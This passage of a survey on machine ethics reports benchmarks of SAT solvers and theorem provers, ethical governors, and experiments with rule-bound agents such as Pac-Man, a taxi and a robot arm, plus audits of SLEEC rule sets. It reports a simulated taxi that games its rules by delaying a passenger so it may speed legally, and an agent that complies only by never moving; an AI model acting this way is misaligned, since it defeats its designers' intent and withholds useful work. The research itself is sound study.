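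The twentyfold saving needed no new hardware, but it depends on the same situations recurring with the same values. On a real ward, the right dose of a painkiller depends on what else the patient has taken, so a saved rule can go out of date within an hour. The programs also learned which actions were harmful by performing them. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend the exhaustive method only where no action would be devastating, which rules out most hospital uses.

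Ethical reasoning may be a trivial part of the computing a real machine does. A self-driving car has to process data from its sensors whether or not it has an ethical governor, and the training beforehand can take far more computing than any single decision.

### Old programs on new computers

When a program from 2020 outperforms one from 2000, part of the improvement comes from the computer. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) investigates how much by running old programs on a new computer and new programs on an old one. The programs are solvers for the satisfiability problem, which a governor using propositional logic has to solve when it doesn't know all the facts.

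The old computer, from 1999, had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor, and the new one, from 2019, had a 2.6 GHz Xeon. Each solver had 15 minutes and the same memory limit for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved by three old solvers and three new ones, using figures from a corrected 2021 version of the paper.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 2003 | 41 | 91 |
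| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 92 | 186 |

Replacing only the computer and replacing only the programs had almost exactly the same effect. Replacing both allowed the solvers to finish nearly everything.

But some old methods gained nothing from the new computer. Fichte and colleagues also tested several solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style to represent different periods. His version of the standard method of the early 1990s solved six problems on both the 1999 and the 2019 computer. His version of the method that replaced it solved 30 on the older computer and 98 on the newer one.

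Both methods guess whether some statement is true, work out what follows, and go back when they reach a contradiction. The newer method also learns from the contradiction. Suppose a solver planning a robot's night guesses that the robot will do errands 3, 8 and 20, but errands 3 and 20 clash. The older method changes its latest guess and carries on, so it may meet the same clash in thousands of other combinations. The newer method works out which guesses caused the clash and adds a rule against doing both 3 and 20, so it never has to explore those combinations.

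When the work grows exponentially with the number of items, a computer 20 times as fast can handle only about four more items. A program that avoids checking most of the combinations can increase the number far more.

Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) called the experiment "bogus" in *The SAT Museum* because the 2020 version counted wrong answers as solutions. One old solver, zChaff, had taken a tenth of a second to declare a problem satisfiable when it wasn't. The 2021 version checked the answers, dropped zChaff, which had got nine wrong, and replaced another faulty solver. The gap between new programs on the old computer and old programs on the new one then shrank from 14 problems to two, partly because a stronger old solver was added. The correction deals with most of the criticism, though Biere and colleagues also object that the test set is small and unusual.

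Their own study used 2,000 problems from six competitions. They restored 24 solvers from between 1992 and 2022, most of them competition winners, and ran them all on the same model of computer from 2016. Newer solvers generally solved more problems than older ones in all six sets. Because the hardware was the same, the whole improvement came from software. Biere and colleagues acknowledge an interest in this result, since they all develop competition solvers or help to run the competition. Developers also tune their solvers on problems from earlier competitions. But newer solvers also generally did better on the 2022 problems, which were new to every solver in the study.

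Progress came in jumps. One came after solvers began, around 2005, to simplify problems before searching (preprocessing), and another came in the late 2010s. Lars Kotthoff, who also ran all the solvers on identical hardware for the AI Index (2021), found little change in the best ones between 2016 and 2018, then large gains in 2019 and 2020. A company that designs a robot to rely on a faster solver next year may have to wait several years for it.

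A governor would also use a solver differently from a competition. Its rules stay the same while a few facts change, so it has to solve a long series of similar problems. Biere and colleagues cite a 2021 study of this kind of use, which found that the competition winners from 2016 to 2020 beat the much older solver MiniSat on only two families of problems. A later study of a different task did find a large improvement, so it is unclear how much of the progress would carry over to a governor.

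### When hardware helps most

Optimisation programs, which look for the best choice within given limits, allow a similar comparison. A governor that adds up the weights of broken rules, as lightweight deontic logic does, has a problem of this type. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, estimated that computers became about 20 times faster for this work over two decades. Algorithms became about nine times faster for problems whose quantities could take any value, and about 50 times faster for problems where some quantities had to be whole numbers, as yes-or-no choices do. Together, these gains made the whole-number problems about 1,000 times faster to solve.

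Individual speedups vary enormously around the averages. With a new program and a new computer, the time to solve one problem fell from 54 seconds to 1.6 seconds, while the time for another fell from 32 hours to less than three seconds. Koch and colleagues say that a problem typically starts out unsolvable, and that a better algorithm is almost always what first makes it solvable. Hardware and algorithms then both speed it up until people consider it easy, and after that most further gains come from hardware.

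Better algorithms are not guaranteed either. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) cites a survey of 113 computing problems, in which algorithms for around half had barely improved. Further work suggested that this is because, for about half the problems, the number of steps in the best known algorithm already grows as slowly as possible as the problem gets larger. Such algorithms, and the computers they run on, may still become faster by a constant factor.

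### Theorem provers since 2006

Bringsjord and colleagues expected theorem provers to keep improving, and they pointed to the annual competitions, chiefly the CADE ATP System Competition (CASC). *The CADE-30 Automated Theorem Proving System Competition* (Sutcliffe, 2026) reports that 19 systems took part in 2025. The next year there were 23. Sutcliffe's *CASC-J13* explains that the organisers also enter the previous winners and an old prover, Prover9, to measure progress.

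Vampire is currently the leading prover. In 2025 it became the first to win all eight divisions, and TU Wien Informatics' *VAMPIRE Proves Itself* (2025) reports that it solved more problems than all its competitors combined. It won every division again in July 2026.

Newer versions aren't always better, though. In 2024, according to competition results published by the TPTP problem library, Vampire 4.9 solved 463 of 500 problems in higher-order logic, which allows general statements about properties as well as individuals. The previous version solved 447. But in 2025, the new Vampire 5.0 solved 449 of that year's problems, and version 4.9 solved 455.

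Faster processors contributed little to these recent gains. The competition's logs from TPTP (2025) and TPTP (2026) list the same Xeon model in both years, and Biere and colleagues also used that model for their museum of solvers. However, the time limit in the logged runs rose from 120 seconds to 180.

The 2006 forecast that provers would improve was right, but it is less clear that the improvement helps a robot. In the 2025 higher-order division, Vampire 5.0 took an average of 6.4 seconds on the problems it solved, and it failed on 51 others. Competition problems are deliberately difficult, so a hospital's rules might be much easier. But the competition scores provers on how many problems they solve within a couple of minutes each, while a governor may need an answer within a tenth of a second every time.

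Average times are a poor guide here because a few questions can take far longer than the rest. *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (2025) reports that Vampire solved about 22 million algebra problems, more than 99.9% of them within the shortest time limit. The other 18,756 needed longer runs, including 2,454 that Vampire solved only in runs with a ten-minute limit. If a robot consulted a prover ten times a second and the same proportion of its questions were slow, it would be delayed about every two minutes.

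### Finding a proof and checking one

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems began to find machine-checked proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A robot about to give an injection can't wait days for a proof, as a mathematician can. An AI system that can prove harder theorems doesn't necessarily prove easy ones within a tenth of a second, so these advances don't directly solve the governor's problem.

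They could help indirectly, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker only has to confirm that each line of the finished proof follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. If it could handle a million steps a second, it would check a 100,000-step proof in a tenth of a second, even if finding that proof had taken a week.

This suits the 2006 proposal, under which every meaningful action comes with a proof that it is permissible. The software that plans the action could submit the proof, and the governor would only have to check it. The proof could come from a conventional prover or from a neural network that nobody understands, because an invalid proof would fail the check. The checker must be reliable, and prover developers have started to give this more attention. TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) reports that the 2026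 competition included awards for a tool that validates automatically generated proofs and for the best proof checker.

However, the planner still has to find the proof before the deadline, so this arrangement only moves the slow work. Searching before the robot starts work could save more time. Suppose an AI system spends a week proving that, under the hospital's code, the robot may give a certain painkiller whenever the patient has a prescription, has no recorded allergy and has had no dose for six hours. On the ward, the governor only has to look up those three facts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord similarly suggest using a library of common proof patterns to reduce the computation their logic requires. The rules that Stenseke and Balkenius's hybrid program saved also work this way, although the program found them by trial and error.

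AI provers could make the most difference here, since a designer can give them as much time as they need. But a library can't contain a separate proof for every situation, so each stored result has to cover a great many. Somebody still has to decide what the robot does when no result applies.

Stored results also have to be proved again when the rules change. If the hospital adds a rule that the robot must not give the painkiller to a patient who is having trouble breathing, the old result no longer holds. The AI system has to search for a new proof that includes the extra condition before the robot can rely on the result again. The governor's check takes a fraction of a second, but it depends on the allergy records, so the governor will approve the injection if those records are wrong.

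### The delays that remain

Nallur was right that faster computers can help, but they account for only part of the speed of modern reasoners. Faster hardware has mostly shortened the wait for answers that programs could already find. That may be enough for a governor with a dozen rules in a simple logic, because Hyper's time of 0.048 seconds is already fast enough for most decisions on a ward.

Problems that once seemed hopeless became solvable mainly because of better algorithms. Knuth's older method, which still solves only six problems, shows how little a faster computer helps without them. The same applies to the large rule sets that Bringsjord and colleagues had in mind in 2006. To search through millions of formulas during a shift, a governor would probably need a way to ignore nearly all of them.

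Neither kind of progress has given provers for expressive logics a guaranteed response time. Even Vampire, the best prover, runs out of time on some problems, and its users can't always predict which. A robot that relies on such a prover needs a safe fallback, however fast its computer is. We don't know how often it would use the fallback, because the largest ethical problem in these timings had only 39 formulas.

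## Experiments with agents whose rules conflict

An agent in the middle of a task has to act or stand still, even when its logic doesn't settle what it should do. Researchers have tested agents in small artificial worlds where every move breaks a rule, or where the agent can meet one duty only by neglecting another. Deontic explosion did not occur in any of these agents, because their designers used logics or scores that tolerate conflict and had decided beforehand what should take priority. Many of the failures had other causes, such as an agent walking into a trap it could have avoided or misjudging where an object was.

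### A Pac-Man that must not eat ghosts

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player's character eats food pellets in a maze while ghosts try to catch it. After eating a "power pellet", it can briefly eat the ghosts for extra points. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues forbade Pac-Man to eat ghosts but kept the points as an incentive to break the rule.

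The maze has 97 pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which wander at random. Pac-Man earns 10 points for eating a pellet, 200 for eating a ghost and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 500 points if a ghost catches it and one point for every time step. It had already learned to play by reinforcement learning, in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The highest possible score is 2,170 if Pac-Man eats ghosts and 1,370 if it doesn't, so following the rule lowers the maximum by 800 points.

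The normative supervisor is an ethical governor that checks Pac-Man's options before it chooses a move. Its rules are in defeasible deontic logic, where stronger rules override weaker ones. Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3 of the maze, and a ghost scared by a power pellet is directly to the north, in row 4:

1. The supervisor translates the state of the game into facts: Pac-Man is at (2, 3), the ghost is at (2, 4), and the ghost is scared.
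2. It generates rules that connect these facts to the ban. A move counts as eating the ghost if the ghost is scared and is in the cell where Pac-Man would end up, or right next to it, since the ghost may move too.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out what the ban forbids. Pac-Man may not go north, where the ghost is, and may not stay put, because the ghost could step into it.
4. The supervisor passes on the remaining moves, which are south, east and west unless there is a wall. Pac-Man takes the one that it expects to bring the most points.

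When Pac-Man is in a narrow corridor with a scared ghost on either side, every move is forbidden, so the supervisor chooses the least bad one. For each move, it assumes that the move is obligatory and subtracts the number of rules this would defeat from the number that would still apply. It then picks the move with the highest score. If there is a separate rule for each ghost, Pac-Man should move, because moving towards one ghost defeats one rule, while staying put defeats two, since either ghost might step into him.

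The supervisor deals with contradictory rules in the same way. If the rules both require and forbid an action and neither side is stronger, SPINdle establishes neither conclusion, and the supervisor falls back on the scores. This keeps Pac-Man moving, but the score only counts rules, so breaking a serious rule affects it no more than breaking a trivial one.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, later ran the same kind of player for 1,000 games with and without the supervisor. Pac-Man ate 1,669 ghosts without the supervisor and only 43 with it. Pac-Man won about 91% of its games either way, but its average score fell from 1,546 to 1,216 with the supervisor.

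Pac-Man ate some of the 43 ghosts in corridors, where it had no better option, and others by accident. If Pac-Man and a ghost reach a power pellet at the same moment, the ghost isn't yet edible when the supervisor checks the move, so no rule forbids the move. Pac-Man then eats the pellet, which makes the ghost edible, and eats the ghost too. The rules don't conflict in this case, and fixing it would require a supervisor that looks further ahead, not a different logic of duty.

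The supervisor also keeps a log of violations, which Neufeld and colleagues used to write better rules. In a "vegetarian" version, where only the blue ghost is off limits, they achieved full compliance after adding rules based on the log. In a longer study, *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) added permissions, a contrary-to-duty obligation and rules that made the game harder to win. They used the log to check whether each violation had been unavoidable.

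### Putting a price on each violation

Hatschka and colleagues kept the game but replaced the prover with answer set programming. In this method, a programmer writes rules, and a solver finds the consistent sets of conclusions that satisfy them, called answer sets. An ordinary constraint eliminates any answer set that breaks it, while breaking a weak constraint only adds a penalty with a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the penalties at the highest level, then uses each lower level only to break ties on the levels above it.

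Plato's dilemma, between the dinner and the child's emergency, comes out roughly like this:

```
:~ -O(help), Happens(emergency). [1:3]
:~ -O(meet).                     [1:2]
:- Do(meet), Do(help).
```

The first line imposes a penalty of weight 1 at level 3 if there is an emergency but no duty to help the child. The next imposes a penalty of weight 1 at level 2 if there is no duty to meet the friend. The last is an ordinary constraint that prevents her from doing both. Further rules require her to carry out every duty in the answer set, so no answer set can contain both duties. An answer set with only the dinner has a penalty of 1 at level 3, and one with only the hospital has a penalty of 1 at level 2. The solver therefore selects the answer set with the hospital.

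Unlike in lightweight deontic logic, trivial duties can't together outweigh an emergency, because no number of dinners at level 2 can take priority over the child at level 3. A designer who wants duties to add up can put them on the same level. However, Hatschka and colleagues found that expressing even simple duties in Pac-Man can require many weak constraints.

They compared their version with the 2021 supervisor. The ghost counts below are their averages converted to 1,000 games.

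| Rules | Method | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Defeasible logic | 90.7% | 1,210 | 23 blue, 20 orange | 10.1 s |
| Vegan | Weak constraints | 91.2% | 1,217 | 13 blue, 18 orange | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian | Defeasible logic | 94.0% | 1,414 | 10 blue, 790 orange | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian | Weak constraints | 90.6% | 1,366 | 1 blue, 788 orange | 6.5 s |
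| Weak vegan | Weak constraints | 89.9% | 1,204 | 2 blue, 43 orange | 6.7 s |

Hatschka and colleagues don't say whether the times are per game, but that seems likely. If so, each move in a winning game would take an ordinary laptop at most about 0.1 seconds with defeasible logic and 0.07 seconds with weak constraints, since the maximum score without ghosts implies that clearing the maze takes at least 100 moves.

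The vegetarian Pac-Man with weak constraints ate fewer blue ghosts but lost more games. Hatschka and colleagues think it probably preferred losing to eating a ghost.

The "weak vegan" rules can conflict with each other. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange ghost unless it has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating a ghost. Stopping might put it in the blue ghost's path, so Hatschka and colleagues ranked the rule about the blue ghost above the other two. Pac-Man ate only two blue ghosts, but this is weak evidence that the ranking works, because the duty to stop arises only after Pac-Man eats a ghost, which happened just 45 times in 1,000 games. The two rules can't have clashed more often than that, and probably clashed much less.

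Answer set programming is still used for this purpose. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) uses it to guide learning agents and explain what they do.

### Training the agent to comply

In a 2022 study, Neufeld tried to teach Pac-Man to comply with the rules, instead of having a supervisor step in at the last moment. During training, the prover checks each move, and Pac-Man receives a penalty if the move is forbidden. Pac-Man learns to predict the points and penalties that each move will eventually lead to. One version of the program combines the two predictions into a single score. Another considers only the moves with the fewest expected penalties and picks the one with the most expected points.

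Neufeld tested this in the large maze and in a tiny one with 15 cells and a single ghost. Each row shows the results of 1,000 games.

| | Tiny maze: won | Score | Ghosts eaten | Large maze: won | Score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor, no ethical training | 68.5% | 442 | 851 | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| Supervisor only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
| Ethical training only | 82.0% | 434 | 142 | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
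| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 1 | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

In the tiny maze, the supervisor prevented every violation but ruined the game. Pac-Man had learned a strategy that involved eating the ghost, and the supervisor kept blocking it without offering an alternative. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that follows a road to the edge of private land and has to turn back. A car that knew about the land in advance would have taken a different route. In the large maze, the trained Pac-Man also learned to avoid some situations where it would be trapped between scared ghosts. Training can therefore prevent some conflicts that a supervisor can only deal with once they arise.

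Training also moves the prover's work to before the agent is in use, so a trained agent needs no prover at run time and can act as fast as it could without any rules. However, training gives weaker assurance than supervision. A supervised Pac-Man makes a forbidden move only if it has no alternative or if the facts change as it acts. Training does not rule out forbidden moves, and the trained Pac-Man ate 142 ghosts in the tiny maze. Neufeld recommends using both methods together, which keeps the stronger assurance but requires checking every move at run time.

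Rules are also harder to change after training. Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue ghost. The supervised Pac-Man used this without retraining, eating 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones. A Pac-Man trained with the new permission still avoided both, because its description of the maze included how many ghosts were nearby but not their colour. Even after Neufeld added the colours and trained it again, it ate 20 orange ghosts. In another test in the large maze, the version that gave avoiding penalties strict priority complied perfectly, but only by never leaving its starting position.

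This kind of training has further gaps when rules conflict. If a stronger rule overrides a weaker one, the prover counts the action as compliant, so the agent gets no penalty. That seems right for a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. But an agent that carelessly gets into a conflict also gets no penalty, so it never learns to avoid conflicts.

Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another duty is broken, fare worse. Suppose an agent ought to keep a promise and, if it doesn't, ought to apologise. It can do only one thing at a time, so the duty to keep the promise forbids everything else, including the apology. The agent therefore receives the same penalty for apologising as for doing nothing. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) reports case studies in which a different system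 of penalties captures these obligations, as well as exceptions and duties that involve time.

### A taxi that waits for its exception

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), criticises supervisors that only filter an agent's actions, because a move that is legal now can make a violation unavoidable later. Like Neufeld, Alcaraz trains an agent to predict rewards and violations separately, but adds a debate about whether each rule applies.

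The agent is a simulated taxi that must not drive on the pavement, break the speed limit or stop on the road. Each interested party supplies arguments for exceptions or against them. For the rule about stopping, the debate goes as follows:

1. The rule forbids stopping on the road.
2. The taxi company argues that taxis may stop to let passengers in. This attacks the rule.
3. The police argue that there is a parking space nearby. This attacks the taxi company's argument.

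The program keeps only the arguments that apply in the current situation and determines which of them remain undefeated. If there is a parking space nearby, the police's argument defeats the company's, and the rule applies. Otherwise, the exception applies and the taxi may stop. Contradictory arguments cause no problem here because the program never combines them into a single set of premises.

After two million training steps, the taxi earned 77 points out of a possible 79 without breaking a rule. The taxi company's rules allowed taxis running late with a passenger to exceed the speed limit in the evening. In a version with no penalty for waiting for a passenger, the taxi put off collecting its passenger until the evening and then drove fast. Alcaraz had not asked for this behaviour, but it earned the maximum reward with no violations.

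Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. It is a problem for anyone who hopes to guarantee good behaviour by proving that an agent keeps to its rules, since the proof would succeed for this taxi. The rules and the exception were consistent and the taxi obeyed them, but they didn't express what a reasonable taxi company would want.

The thesis also compares strict and tolerant agents. When a short cut across the pavement would save time, the strict taxi went the long way round, while a taxi allowed a single violation took the short cut. However, the taxi's rules never forced it to choose which rule to break, and the basic design treats all rules as equally important. These experiments therefore tested disagreements about exceptions more than conflicts between duties.

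A laptop took an average of six milliseconds to work out which arguments survive in debates with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks between them. These debates are far larger than the trolley problems with 39 formulas. The average doesn't include the time needed to build the arguments from what the taxi perceives.

### Two people and a hole

In 2014, Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory tested a conflict on physical robots. One small wheeled robot acted as a rescuer, and others stood in for people heading towards a hole. The rescuer could save them by getting in their way.

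This robot used no deontic logic. As Dennis and Fisher describe it, the robot simulated each move it could make, along with the likely movements of everybody else. It then scored the results by how close the people came to danger, how close it came to danger itself, and how close it got to its own goal. It combined these into a weighted sum and chose the move with the highest total. (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield later turned the scores into logical rules so that they could verify the controller.)

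The rescuer saved the person when only one was in danger, but with two in danger, it saved neither in 14 of 33 trials. In those trials, it set off towards one, turned towards the other, and lost so much time that both fell in.

The robot had no premises that could contradict each other, and it always produced an answer, but the answer kept changing. When two people are in nearly equal danger, a small movement can reverse which rescue scores higher. The robot kept rescoring its options, and nothing in its design committed it to its earlier choice. A machine can therefore fail in a conflict even if its designers have avoided logical contradictions.

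The same thing could happen to the woman with twins at different schools. If her program broke the tie again at every junction, she might spend the afternoon driving back and forth between them. The program has to choose once and remember the choice, which takes hardly any computing power.

### Keeping a commitment

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) studies the value of commitment in an agent that drives a rescue vehicle on a simulated grid of 400 cells. A user assigns the agent one of five victims, each of whom dies after 45 units of time. The vehicle can carry two people, and a rule forbids it to enter hazard zones. The agent may come across other victims on the way.

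They compared five agents in 1,000 random scenarios. In the results below, crossing a hazard zone broke the rule but took no extra time.

| Agent | Keeps out of hazard zones | Makes detours for other victims | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time | 81.1% |

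The utilitarian-deontic agent lost its assigned victim about half the time because it kept stopping for people who were closer. The dutiful agent differs mainly in that it checks before each detour whether it can still keep its original commitment. It rescued its assigned victim far more often and also saved more people overall, averaging 1.54 per scenario against 1.36, so going for the nearest victim was a poor strategy even by the utilitarian standard of total lives saved.

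Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say little about the victims lost when an agent obeys the hazard-zone rule. The amoral agent, which ignored the rule, succeeded in all 1,000 scenarios, but the deontic agent failed to reach its victim in 189 of them. Some of these deaths may be due to clumsy detours, because the deontic agent swaps one step at a time instead of planning a new route. But a real rescue service would want to know whether keeping out of the smoke justifies losing a victim. The designers had already decided this for the three agents that kept out of hazard zones, by making the ban absolute. Only the utilitarian agent could weigh hazards against rescues, and it did so only when it considered a detour.

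When crossing a hazard zone also took extra time, the amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6%, below the deontic agent's 81.3%. In that version, following the rule often meant taking the faster route anyway, so it hindered the deontic agent less.

### Contradictory orders for a robot arm

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, included a contradiction in their rules. A simulated robot arm has to push a cube across a grid of nine cells to the opposite side, and the centre cell is normally off limits. A yellow sign means the cube must visit a yellow cell first, and a green sign means it may enter the centre. A red sign creates the contradiction, because the cube must then enter the centre while the original ban still applies.

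The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, and the designers wrote one that requires the arm to stop moving when the contradiction arises. They compared three versions of the arm. The law-abiding version discards any push it predicts will break a rule. It had to stop at 1,311 decision points and did so every time. A version that weighs a penalty for violations against progress stopped at 215 of the 568 points where it had to. A version that ignores the rules stopped at none of its 523.

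This is good evidence that an agent can behave predictably despite a contradiction if somebody has foreseen it and written a rule for it. But this rule was easy to write because stopping the arm does no harm to a cube on a table. If the hospital robot stopped, it would leave a patient in extreme pain.

The arm did much worse at the simpler task of keeping the cube out of the centre. In 400 runs of each version, the law-abiding arm kept every part of the cube out of illegal cells 64.7% of the time, compared with about 11% for the arm that ignored the law. When Waldner and colleagues gave the program the cube's exact position, its success rate rose to 93%, so most of the failures came from errors in perceiving where the cube was.

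The arm normally has to work from camera images. A learned model predicts the result of each push, and another program reads the cube's position from the prediction. The cells were about 13 centimetres wide, and the position was wrong by 3.1 centimetres on average. In the worst 1% of cases, it was wrong by at least 19 centimetres, so the arm could push the cube into the forbidden cell even after correctly proving that the predicted push was legal. Enlarging the cube's outline by four centimetres in the program's calculations, as a safety margin, raised compliance to 88.7%.

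Perception errors also interfered with a contrary-to-duty rule, which requires the arm to remove the cube from the centre if it is there illegally. Waldner and colleagues found that the rule came into force 129 times for the law-abiding arm. The logic handled the obligation properly, but in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't in the centre, so there was no violation to correct.

In another test, they changed the law in the middle of a run by adding a duty to return the cube to its starting cell. In 152 of 400 runs, the cube was in the centre when the law changed, and in most of these the change withdrew its permission to be there. In 114 of the 152, the arm moved the cube to a legal cell by the next step. An agent trained to follow the old rules would probably have needed retraining.

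The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per action. A faster computer would help this robot considerably, almost entirely by shortening the planning.

Waldner and colleagues also rescored the same runs under different readings of the ban. The law-abiding arm complied in 97.8% of runs if the cube counted as "in" the centre cell only when its midpoint came to rest there, but in only 65.5% if any part of the cube counted at any point along its path. Both readings are reasonable, even though the rule seems unambiguous, and the engineers had to choose one before the prover could use the rule.

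## Audits of rule sets written for real machines

Those experiments used rules chosen to test an agent, and Waldner's team included a contradiction on purpose. People who write rules for a working machine try to avoid contradictions, so their rule sets are a better guide to how often contradictions arise by accident.

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) covers 233 rules for nine systems, including a robot that helps people get dressed and a program that monitors drivers' attention. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules, in teams of two to five per system. Each team reviewed its rules by hand. Colleagues who hadn't written any of the rules then ran a program to look for problems the review had missed. Only one of the nine systems was in use, and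 the others were designs or prototypes.

### When, then, unless

The teams used a rule language called SLEEC, short for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". It is close to ordinary English:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
unless underDressed
```

The robot must open the curtains within half an hour of the user asking, unless the user is undressed. Names that start with a capital letter refer to events, and the others refer to things the robot can measure. An exception can also introduce a different duty, and "otherwise" introduces a fallback if the robot misses a deadline.

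The checking program turns each exception into an ordinary condition, so this rule becomes "when the user asks and is not undressed, open the curtains within 30 minutes". An exception ranks one consideration above another within a single rule, but the language has no way to rank two separate rules, so somebody has to rewrite them if they conflict.

Feng and colleagues looked for five kinds of problem:

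- A vacuous conflict makes a rule impossible to follow whenever it applies. For example, one rule might require the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, while another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after a request.
- A situational conflict arises only after a particular sequence of events.
- A redundant rule adds nothing to the others. If a request obliges the robot to give a signal at once, and the signal obliges it to open the curtains within 20 minutes, a rule that gives it 30 minutes is unnecessary.
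- A rule set is too restrictive if it stops the machine from doing its job. Suppose the robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a user's fall, and must leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It then can't stay with the user for half an hour, even if its designers want it to.
- A rule set is insufficient if the machine can obey every rule and still do something bad. The rule writers had to discuss, for example, whether it was bad to let patients disconnect the sensors that track their health.

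Only the vacuous and situational conflicts are contradictions.

### From two rules to a diagnosis

The next example changes one of Feng and colleagues' slightly, so that the robot protects the privacy of an undressed user:

```
A  when SupportCalled then OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
B  when OpenCurtainRequest and underDressed
   then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
```

On most days the robot can obey both rules. But suppose it calls for support at 2:00, which gives it until 2:40 to open the curtains. At 2:10 the curtains are still closed, and the undressed user asks the robot to open them. Rule B now forbids opening them until 2:40, so the robot must break one of the rules.

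Small changes make the conflict disappear. If the user asks at 2:05, rule B expires at 2:35, and the robot has five minutes left to obey rule A. If the robot opens the curtains at 2:01, it has already obeyed rule A by the time the user asks. To find the conflict, someone reviewing the rules by hand would have to think of the right events in the right order at the right times.

The checker translates the rules into a form of first-order logic and asks a solver for a timeline that meets these conditions:

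1. The robot has not broken any rule so far.
2. A rule has just come into force.
3. Duties already in force rule out every way of obeying it.

If the solver finds such a timeline, the rules conflict. The checker then adds the timeline to the rules as a set of facts and derives a contradiction. The steps of that proof show which clauses are responsible. For the curtains, the diagnosis would look roughly like this:

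```
Situational conflict:
  at minute 0:   SupportCalled
  at minute 10:  OpenCurtainRequest, underDressed = true
For rule B:      not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
Because of A:    OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
```

### What the audit found

| System | Rules | Exceptions | Conflicts | Redundant rules | Too restrictive | Insufficient | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-care robot | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
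| Forest-protection drone | 15 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Car that gives way to emergency vehicles | 19 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Health sensors | 29 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Factory robot | 20 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Hospital triage system | 26 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Checker for data-processing contracts | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
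| Driver-attention monitor | 28 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 233 | 111 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 |

The checker found 20 conflicts, about one for every 12 rules, and six of the nine rule sets had at least one. All 20 were situational. Each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 things the machine could measure. Feng and colleagues think the manual review had probably already removed any vacuous conflicts.

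Gaps were about twice as common as contradictions. In 38 cases, the rules allowed something that their writers considered bad. This ratio may not hold generally, because the number of gaps found depends partly on how many bad outcomes the teams thought to test. The six false alarms were also apparent gaps. The teams had described some concerns too generally, and decided on reflection that the rules didn't need to address them.

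The genuine problems in the table add up to 68, but the paper's summary gives 62 and its record of repairs covers 63. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a newer version of the checker, gives 40 for what appear to be the same 233 rules. The figure of 20 conflicts is more reliable, since it appears in both the text and results table of the 2024 audit.

Writing exceptions may help to prevent conflicts. The driver-attention monitor had the fewest exceptions and the most conflicts, while the dressing robot had 39 exceptions and one conflict. But the health sensors and the contract checker had only four exceptions each and no conflicts, so other differences between the systems must matter too.

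Checking a rule set took 20 to 46 seconds on an ordinary laptop, a negligible delay for people still writing the rules. Developing and evaluating the nine case studies took about 140 hours.

To fix the problems, the teams added 52 rules, refined 20, deleted nine and merged six. They also added 15 definitions of events or measurements, and classified one case in the driver-attention monitor as too complex. The checker identified which clauses conflicted but not how to resolve the conflict, and the teams asked for help with resolving it.

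### What the checker misses

The checker treats the names in the rules as symbols without meaning. Suppose one rule requires a robot with a low battery to mute its notifications, and another requires it to send the user a warning. A person can tell that these conflict, but the checker treats "MuteNotifications" and "SendUserWarning" as two different events that can both happen.

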